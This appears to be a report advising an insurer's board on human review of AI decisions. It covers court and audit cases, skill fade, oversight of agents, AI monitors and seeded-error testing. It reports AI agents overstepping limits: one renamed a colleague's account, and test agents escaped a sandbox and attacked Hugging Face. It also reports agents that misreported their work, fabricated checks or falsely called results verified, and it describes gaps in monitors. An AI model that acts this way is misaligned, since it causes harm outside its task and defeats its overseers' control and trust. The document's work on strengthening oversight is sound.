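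Customers sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on whether the case could continue. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects Cigna's reading of a policy term that requires a medical director to decide whether treatment is necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not satisfy that term by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, on the facts alleged, doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

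The judge also ruled partly in Cigna's favour, dismissing the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits and finding no genuine dispute that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. The rest of the case is unresolved. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the trial was set for November 2027.

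PxDx was probably not AI, so the case is evidence about human review rather than about AI. The software compared codes with a list that people wrote, not one it inferred from data. That makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and ProPublica and the plaintiffs call it one. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm but admits using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

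If the reporting is right, Cigna's medical directors lacked the time and information that review requires. The evidence that incentives also undermined review is weaker. ProPublica reports that the directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, but not that their pay depended on it. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims.

A second American insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used more advanced automation to help review requests for care before patients received it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers requests for care after a hospital stay, such as a place in a nursing facility. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, as it introduced several automation projects. In April 2021 an internal committee approved one called "Machine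 Assisted Prior Authorization". The committee heard that a doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence, and that the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests.

The report does not establish that automation caused the extra denials. When another tool produced more denials in testing, the company said the tool had found evidence the original reviewers missed. The minutes saved are also ambiguous, because the software might have found the right page faster. A board that hears a similar figure should ask which part of the review no longer takes place.

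### Ofqual's grading algorithm

In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust students' grades in line with their schools' past results. EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. Teachers may predict too generously, so some of the lower grades may have been correct.

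Review failed because Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Ofqual also restricted information. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

The algorithm was a statistical procedure that most people would not call AI, and EDPS does not describe it as AI. The advisory group could not change or stop anything, so it was not carrying out human review in the strict sense. If a proposal lists an expert panel among its safeguards, the board should find out what happens when the panel objects.

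### Durham's risk tool

In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, which helped officers decide whether to charge them or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme. HART used machine learning, so it was AI, although EDPS describes it only as an algorithmic system. The officers kept the final decision.

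EDPS presents HART as a classic case of automation bias and says that officers frequently followed its recommendations. But EDPS gives thin evidence for this. It quotes observers who said the scores "guided" decisions, and reports concerns that officers "might" rely on them too much. Officers who often agree with a tool may be deferring to it, or may have reached the same view themselves. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often officers agreed with HART when it was wrong.

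This account does not establish that Durham's officers lacked time, information or authority, or that anyone penalised them for disagreeing. The suspected failure is in how they used their authority. HART therefore illustrates the risk that people with formal discretion may not exercise independent judgement, but it is weak evidence that this happened in Durham.

### Skill fades without practice

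Human review can fail even when an organisation provides all four conditions, because reviewers who rarely do the work themselves may get worse at it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating industrial control rooms takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators skilled but leaves them to handle abnormal situations.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) brings together evidence from several professions. In research on skill retention, people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones when they didn't use them. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for instance, keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total flying experience did. The insurer therefore can't assume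 that a reviewer with 20 years' experience could still decide a claim unaided if she has spent the last three years approving recommendations.

The closest evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can point out adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors did without the software, before and after their centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

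The study was observational, so it can't show that the doctors lost skill. As Gan and Gan point out, the fall in the detection rate could also come from less effort, different patients or some other change over the same period. For example, if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The remedy depends on the cause, because practice can restore a lost skill but won't help if the patients have changed. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a tool to different teams in random order and testing each team without it, which would separate these explanations much better.

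### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Suppose the insurer buys a second tool that flags probable wrong denials, and its reviewers come to depend on it. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this situation to work out how much human skill an organisation would choose to maintain, and what would happen if the checking tool failed. In their illustration, reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs, and the share of errors they detect is:

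*detection = Φ(√(baseline + skill + checker) − 1.645)*

The three terms under the square root measure the evidence from each source. The baseline is what people can notice without special training, skill is what trained reviewers add, and the checker is the automated tool. Φ is the standard function for turning a score into a probability on a bell curve, and 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%.

Additional evidence helps less when there is already plenty. The baseline amount of evidence is 0.25, to which the weakest checker adds 2.25 and the strongest 16. The first unit of human skill raises detection from about 47% to 59% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the strongest. Because skill is expensive to maintain, an organisation with the strongest checker has much less reason to pay for it, even if it bears all the losses from missed errors and knows that skills fade.

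The table gives Gan and Gan's results for three checkers that each fail after working for a long time. The results come from a model with chosen numbers, not from measurements of any organisation.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
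| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker normally performs best, but it performs worst on the day the checker fails. It starts rebuilding its skills immediately and closes most of the gap within ten periods, but the errors it missed in the meantime have already taken effect.

Choosing the strongest checker is reasonable in the model. Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation that does so misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a missed error. For the insurer's physiotherapy claims, only the average may matter. For urgent infusions, a board might reasonably require a minimum detection rate at all times. Guaranteeing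 at least 50% detection during any failure would add about 15% to the cost for the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing for the other two.

An organisation can also compensate by being more cautious while the checker is down. In the model, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5% raises detection on the first day of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, even though reviewers are no more skilled. For claims that can wait, the insurer could hold all denial letters until the tool is working again.

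The result depends on Gan and Gan's assumption that skill and the checker can partly substitute for each other. Some tools make an expert more valuable, and improving those tools need not weaken the case for skill. The model also leaves out automation bias and covers only failures that somebody has recognised, so an organisation whose checker fails without anyone noticing could have worse results than those in the table.

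### Why retraining comes too late

Retraining reviewers after the tool fails is not enough, as Gan and Gan show with a simple calculation. Suppose the insurer needs 1 unit of skill to meet its detection target, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods before new training has any effect. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it has 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it misses the target until the training takes effect.

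To have 1 unit left after three periods of loss, it must start with more:

*1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372*

On the day the tool fails, the insurer therefore needs 37% more skill than the target requires. The figures are hypothetical, and the answer is sensitive to them. If skill faded by 20% a period, the insurer would need to start with about 1.95 units, nearly double the target. It would need less if training already under way finished in time, qualified help arrived sooner, or working without the tool kept the reviewers in practice.

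### Minimum practice and what it costs

Rules in nuclear power and aviation already require operators and pilots to keep in practice. As Gan and Gan describe the American rules, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

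Requiring a minimum number of hours or landings does not guarantee that people keep the right skills. A reactor operator's seven required shifts could all be uneventful, which is presumably why the rules also require tests and rehearsals. Three landings may maintain a pilot's manual skills without exercising the judgement needed when the automation is misleading. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch unaided, rather than on hours.

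Encouraging practice is a weak safeguard if no one measures how much of it happens. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often they did.

Gan and Gan do not estimate the burden of the reactor and pilot rules. The reactor minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, which adds little work for someone who already works those shifts but a good deal for a licence holder who has moved to a desk job. For an organisation that uses AI, the main drawback of practice is losing some of the speed that justified buying the system.

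The insurer could have its reviewers decide 120 of their 4,000 monthly claims before seeing the system's recommendation. At 20 minutes each, this would take 40 hours instead of the usual 12. The extra 28 hours are 7% of the 400 hours it spends on review each month, not counting the time needed to check the answers against full hospital records. Management should budget those hours before the board approves the system, because practice with no visible output is easy to cut once a backlog builds up.

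## Reviewing AI agents that act faster than people can follow

So far, the insurer's software has only made recommendations, apart from the letter that goes out after 48 hours. Suppose the vendor offers an AI agent that handles the whole claim. It requests records from the hospital, looks up the policy, decides, writes the letter, updates the patient's file and pays the bill. A typical claim takes 25 actions and a few minutes. The reviewer can no longer compare one recommendation with one file, because a mistake in the third action may affect the 22 that follow, and some of those, such as paying the bill, have effects outside the agent.

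*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had not copied any code, and the account still had the wrong name.

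A manager who read only the last message would learn that the task was unfinished, but not that the agent had renamed a user account. Restarting the agent would not restore the old name.

### Where agents' errors begin

The same study, from November 2026, examines 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer questions and write software. In the 88 runs from one collection, the first error that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a further 67% of the run later. In a claim that takes 25 actions, the error would come at about the fifth action and the failure would become visible about 17 actions later.

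About 42% of these first errors were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check the agent never made.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, an agent saw the evidence and did nothing, sometimes even after acknowledging the problem. One agent, assigned to verify distances to some gyms, noted that the figures were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

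Raising an alarm did not help much either. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the original error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

Reviewers who read only the final answer can also miss what happened. In 25 of 58 runs in one set, the AI provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

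The researchers also judged which controls could have detected and reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Task limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the real system before it acts | 43% |
| A rule that ends a stalled run | 40% |
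| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

These percentages are rough because Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the classification, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. No people took part in the runs, so the 33% is a judgement about where a person could have stepped in, not a measure of how often one would succeed. The sample consists of failures in test environments, so it can't show how often agents fail in real work. The ranking is still a good reason not to rely on human approval as the only control.

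### Approving the plan

A reviewer can approve the agent's list of intended steps before it acts, which is useful because errors begin early. But the list is only a forecast. If the hospital's reply is missing a page, the agent has to decide what to do next, and the approved steps may not cover that.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents at work. The developers supervised their agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and checking the result. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which Passi co-wrote, developers in the interview study treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

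People may also approve whatever the agent prefers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which each participant's AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. The report does not give the rate for people choosing without an agent, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents influenced their choices.

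### Approving every action

If the agent has to ask before each action, the reviewer can stop it before it does anything, but she sees each step in isolation. At the software company, a request to rename an account might have looked like routine administration.

The number of requests is the bigger problem. At 25 actions for each of 10,000 claims, the insurer's reviewers would face 250,000 requests a month. In their 400 hours, they would have less than six seconds for each one.

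People who approve one request after another tend to stop paying close attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue". The paper points out that the approver is often also the person who wants the job finished. Waiting for a person also visibly slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A team that sees such a figure will be tempted to remove the approvals.

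The evidence that approval fatigue makes people miss agents' errors is only suggestive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that relies largely on users' own accounts and on research into older kinds of automation. The interviews provide more direct evidence of shortcuts. Some developers treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research showing that code can pass its tests and still not work.

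The interviews did not measure how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Passi contributed to both papers, so the papers are not fully independent. But 13 of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find supervision harder.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. The paper also argues that supervising agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. Even if people do adapt, the insurer's reviewers can't make a sound decision in six seconds.

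The insurer could watch for fatigue by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on these measures instead of reviewing better. A board should also ask whether the vendor uses approvals to train the agent. If it does, tired reviewers' approvals could teach the agent to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

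### Approving only what cannot be undone

A more practical arrangement lets the agent do routine work alone but makes it wait for a reviewer's approval before consequential actions. The reviewer then sees far fewer requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests giving the reviewer alternatives to choose from, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject.

Even so, the list of actions that wait for human approval has to be short. If the insurer's agent needed approval for just one action per claim, reviewers would get 10,000 requests a month and have 2.4 minutes for each. The insurer would do better to let the agent approve routine treatments on its own and hold only denials and large payments for review.

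This arrangement fails when someone classifies an action wrongly. Actions that look harmless individually can cause harm together, as when an agent asks a busy hospital for the same record 40 times. An action may also be reversible in theory but not in practice. The insurer can correct a denial letter, but the patient may already have lost her treatment.

Such rules catch only what somebody has defined as risky. Pistillo and colleagues note that users of one such tool can change which categories it blocks and which exceptions it allows. The board should therefore know who at the insurer is allowed to change those settings, because otherwise a team with a backlog could move denial letters into the routine category.

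The reviewer also sees the action late. By the time a denial letter reaches her, the agent may have taken 20 actions based on a false assumption, and its summary will probably repeat that assumption, so she needs the hospital's original request as well as a record of the agent's actions. One remedy is batch review, in which the agent finishes a task and the reviewer then sees all its changes together. She could then notice that the agent had sent its question to the wrong person. But batch review can prevent harm only if the software holds all the changes until she approves them.

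### Reading a sample afterwards

A reviewer who reads completed cases can see the whole sequence of actions without an agent waiting for her answer. Her review can reveal recurring faults, but it comes too late to prevent them in the cases she reads. If she reads only a small sample, she will also usually miss rare failures.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 claims a month and causes serious harm in ten of them. If the insurer reads 100 claims chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten. Finding no harm in the sample is therefore very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

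Agents can give misleading accounts of their own work, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. At the insurer, separate software should keep that log, and the agent should not have permission to change it.

### AI monitors and the people behind them

An AI monitor is an automated system, often itself an AI model, that checks another AI system's activity and flags cases for people. It can read everything an agent does, faster than any person could. The human reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, and sometimes only an AI-written summary of it, so she won't see a failure that the monitor misses.

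The companies that build the most advanced AI models rely more heavily than anyone on automated monitors to select which work people review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an individual agent's work) a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

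Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between one and ten of every 100,000 internal coding sessions at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went to a person for review.

Both sets of figures come from what the companies chose to publish. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, also gives about 50 a week, and adds that software filters out false alarms before people see anything. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform and OpenAI's cover coding sessions. Both count only dedicated safety review, not the checks employees make on their own agents' work.

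These tiny percentages do not by themselves show that the review is bad. Anthropic's figures imply at least 50 million transcripts a week. At six minutes each, reading them all would take 125,000 people working 40 hours a week. The quality of the review depends on how many of the serious cases it covers, and 50 well-chosen transcripts could include most of them. A monitor can also read the evidence that the agent ignored, as the independent judge in the study of failed runs would. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in real transcripts and checking which failures the monitors missed.

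Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers, which is the weakness of this defence. Each week, about 99,950 of Anthropic's flagged transcripts never reach a person, so oversight depends heavily on the filter. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the AI summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents they check. The commentary on Anthropic's report adds that monitoring does not cover all use of agents at the company.

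People could not do this much reading, so there is a strong case for using AI monitors. The case for trusting the monitors and human reviewers together is much weaker, because the public evidence does not show how many serious failures get past both.

Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures that would help. One is end-to-end detection, measured by planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The other is the time to review and fix a problem, which is the sum of three delays:

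*agent's action to flag + flag to human review + human review to fix*

OpenAI disclosed an incident that illustrates the delays. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A company that reported only how quickly its staff open an alert would have missed nearly all of this delay.

The time can also grow suddenly. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people still read 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not by enough. They want governments to collect both measures from AI companies, but any board could ask for them about its own agents.

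### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack.

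The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. Staff repair the affected system, and testing later resumes |
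| 8 July | Agents start communicating again |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests |
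| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident and blocks the tests entirely |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Eight days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's systems and the alert at OpenAI. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a flagged transcript within a week. Review at that speed helps people learn about a problem, but it is far too slow to stop an attack like this one.

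The alert on 19 July came from what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's teams had already seen some of the same behaviour in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

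This account of the response comes from OpenAI. METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation. METR also had to rely for much of its analysis on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The main dates are still enough to show that OpenAI depended on people connecting separate observations. If unapproved internet access had ended the test automatically in May, nobody would have needed to understand first why that access mattered.

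Anthropic has since built something close to that rule. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an AI monitor that looks for attempts to leave a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent has already stopped by the time the person investigates.

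Ending the task matters because, according to Pistillo and colleagues, most monitors that can block an agent's actions stop only the individual action, and the agent keeps working. Ending tasks more readily would slow the work somewhat, and false alarms would interrupt useful tasks. For an insurer's claims agent, a few interrupted claims a day would probably be acceptable.

### What a board can specify

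A board cannot approve each action or foresee every plan. It can decide what the agent may do alone, which actions must wait for a person, and what happens if nobody answers. The insurer's board might approve something like this:

| Action | What the agent may do alone | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Open the files for the claim it is handling | No approval needed |
| Request a missing page | Ask the hospital up to three times | No approval needed. After the third request, the claim goes to staff |
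| Approve treatment | Approve routine treatment up to a fixed cost | Costlier claims wait, and urgent ones go to the clinician on duty |
| Deny treatment that can wait | Draft the letter | The letter stays unsent |
| Deny urgent treatment | Draft the letter and alert the clinician on duty | After two hours the deputy gets the alert. After four, the software approves the treatment |
| Change user accounts, its own permissions or its monitoring | Nothing | The software blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts the security team |

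The insurer should enforce these limits through the agent's access rights. An agent may not follow an instruction such as "do not change user accounts", but without administrator access it can't easily rename an account, even if it concludes that the task requires it.

When no reviewer answers, the software should default to the action that would do less harm if it were wrong. For most denials, that means waiting. For an urgent infusion, waiting can harm the patient as much as a refusal, so the software approves the treatment and the insurer accepts that it will sometimes pay for care the policy doesn't cover. Directors should choose the default themselves, because the choice trades the company's money against patients' health.

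The board should also limit how many approvals can wait in the queue. If more than 100 are waiting, for example, the agent could stop taking new claims until reviewers catch up. Without such a limit, the agent will keep producing requests at its own speed, and managers will have to choose between letting the backlog grow and approving requests that nobody has read.

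## Testing the review before approval

The insurer's 60% detection rate and the other percentages in its calculation are so far assumptions. Management can measure most of them before the board votes. To do so, management has to run the system for a month or two without letting the system decide anything, and hide known errors among the recommendations that reviewers see.

### Running the system without effect

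In a parallel run, the AI system makes recommendations on real claims while existing staff decide the same claims without seeing its recommendations, so the system doesn't affect any decision. After a month, the insurer can compare 10,000 recommendations with 10,000 human decisions.

Where staff and the system disagree, at least one is wrong, and someone with the full hospital records has to find out which. That person should also check a random sample of the claims they agree on, because both may have overlooked the same missing page. The insurer then has a measured error rate and a set of the system's real mistakes. It can also test its routing rule by counting how many of the wrong denials the rule would have sent to a reviewer.

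That count is much harder to get after launch, when staff no longer decide every claim. Suppose 90 of the 6,000 monthly recommendations that skip review are wrong denials, and the insurer checks a random 400 of the 6,000. It will find about six. Finding six would be consistent with about 33 to 194 wrong denials among the 6,000, so coverage could be anywhere from 52% to 86%.

### Planting known errors

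A parallel run can measure the reviewers as well as the system if the insurer mixes known errors, called seeded errors, into the real recommendations. Reviewers then work through the recommendations as they would after launch, and the insurer checks whether they catch the seeded errors. The system's natural errors are useful too, but the most serious kinds may be too rare to give a useful count, and people may disagree about which answer was right.

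The types of error to seed come from the failure chain. For the insurer, these include a missing page, a misread billing code, a treatment date from another claim and an exclusion applied to the wrong treatment. Missing information deserves particular attention. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and together the reviewers found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

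Each type of planted error should come in obvious and subtle versions, with a separate detection rate for each. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer caught about half of the planted numerical, mathematical and general errors but only 9% of the false citations. Most of the AI reviewers tested also caught more errors when the errors were more blatant.

The test should not make errors much more common than in ordinary work, because people are better at finding things that appear often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for either of two targets. At first, each target appeared on 10% of screens. When extra screens raised one target's share to 27.5%, students found that target on 78.9% of the original screens that contained it, up from 70.5%. Searching for letters is far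 simpler than reviewing claims, but the result gives good reason to distrust a test in which half the cases are wrong.

About 5% of the recommendations the insurer's reviewers see are wrong denials. Adding 400 seeded errors in one month would raise that to 14%. The insurer could instead keep the rate at about 5% by removing a known wrong denial for each seeded one it adds, which would spread the 400 errors over about two months.

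Reviewers, whether human or AI, should not know which cases are seeded with errors, or how many. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer made no checks about three-quarters of the time when told in its prompt that only 2% of drafts had errors.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a test of this kind on people. Twelve experts rated 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI system's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted, and the altered scores looked like the others.

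The researchers planted 34 errors and then discarded eight as unfair tests, for example because the right score was unclear. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They also often noticed an error without changing their own rating. A reviewer at the insurer could likewise doubt a denial and still let the letter go out, so the test has to record both what she notices and what she does.

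For each seeded error, and for a larger number of correct recommendations, the insurer should therefore record:

- whether the reviewer questioned it;
- what she did next;
- how long she took, including the time in the queue;
- whether her action would have come before the letter or the hospital's deadline.

The test includes correct recommendations to measure false alarms. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best AI reviewer may have raised any number of needless objections while finding its 71 errors.

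Reviewers should have their normal screens, their normal targets and the usual number of claims waiting. For an AI agent, the seeded errors should go through the AI monitor first, so that the test measures the end-to-end detection that Pistillo and colleagues propose.

### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

No letters go out during a parallel run, so a seeded denial should not reach anyone. It could still do harm if a reviewer phones a hospital about it or somebody copies it into a live file. Once the system is in use, a seeded denial that a reviewer misses could go out as a real letter. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends regular tests with injected anomalies, but only where they do not affect individuals or impair the operators' work.

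The safest seeded case is a copy of a closed claim with an invented patient and its own reference number. The letter software can keep a list of these numbers and block any letter for them, whatever the reviewer decides. The insurer should test the block with a few dummy claims before relying on it.

A test coordinator from outside the claims department should keep the list, and the hospital phone number in each seeded file should reach that coordinator. Reviewing 400 seeded claims at six minutes each takes 40 hours, and the insurer has to pay for extra staff to cover that time. Otherwise, reviewers would have 40 fewer hours for real patients' claims.

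### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 29 seeded errors. If their true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of this would be 4.7% (0.9^29). The insurer can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If reviewers miss one error, the test needs 46 seeded errors to support the same claim. With no misses, it needs 59 to support a detection rate of at least 95%, and 299 for at least 99%, at the same confidence level.

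Most reviews will miss some errors, in which case the test gives an estimated miss rate with a range around it. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of such tests.

| Errors caught | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

A test with eight times as many errors gives an interval about a third as wide. The first row matters most to the insurer. If the insurer's 60% came from a test with 50 errors, between about 167 and 219 wrong denials could be getting through each month, while the board paper gives only the single figure of 192.

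Splitting the errors by type widens the intervals again. Fifty errors divided evenly among five types leave ten of each, and catching eight of ten is compatible with a detection rate from 44% to 97%. A board that cares most about one type, such as denials of urgent infusions, should ask for a test with enough errors of that type to narrow the interval.

Showing the same error to more people doesn't make up for testing too few errors. Dong and colleagues collected 312 judgements by showing 26 errors to 12 experts, but they still had only 26 errors, all from 12 videos. They allowed for this when they calculated their intervals. The insurer should also decide how many errors to use before the test begins, because a manager who keeps testing until reviewers catch 29 in a row will eventually succeed.

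### What airports have learned

Airports have run seeded-error tests for years. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should spot the threat, and learns afterwards that it was fictional. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

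Some of the images are recognizable as fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of them and found 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked badly placed or because no terrorist would have left it there. The share was 8% when the system put the threat in a bag and 65% when it put the threat among loose items in a tray.

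Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners. Reviewers could also recognize the insurer's seeded claims, for instance if the invented patients have no earlier claims. After the test, the insurer could ask reviewers to guess which claims were seeded. If they do better than chance, the detection rate is probably too high.

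The United States also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that when an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had run them. The earlier pass rates had therefore probably been too high. TSA officials already suspected that the tests were not staying secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

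The size of the gap is classified, but the gap narrowed over the following months, after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local managers. The lesson for the insurer is that the head of claims, who wants the system approved, should not run the test used to decide whether it is good enough.

TIP records were also incomplete. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database, partly because TSA had switched TIP off on some new X-ray machines over a software problem. Screeners on those machines were not being tested. According to GAO, TSA later acted on the recommendation to collect complete data. A board that receives regular test results should also ask which teams are missing from them.

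### Running the same claim again

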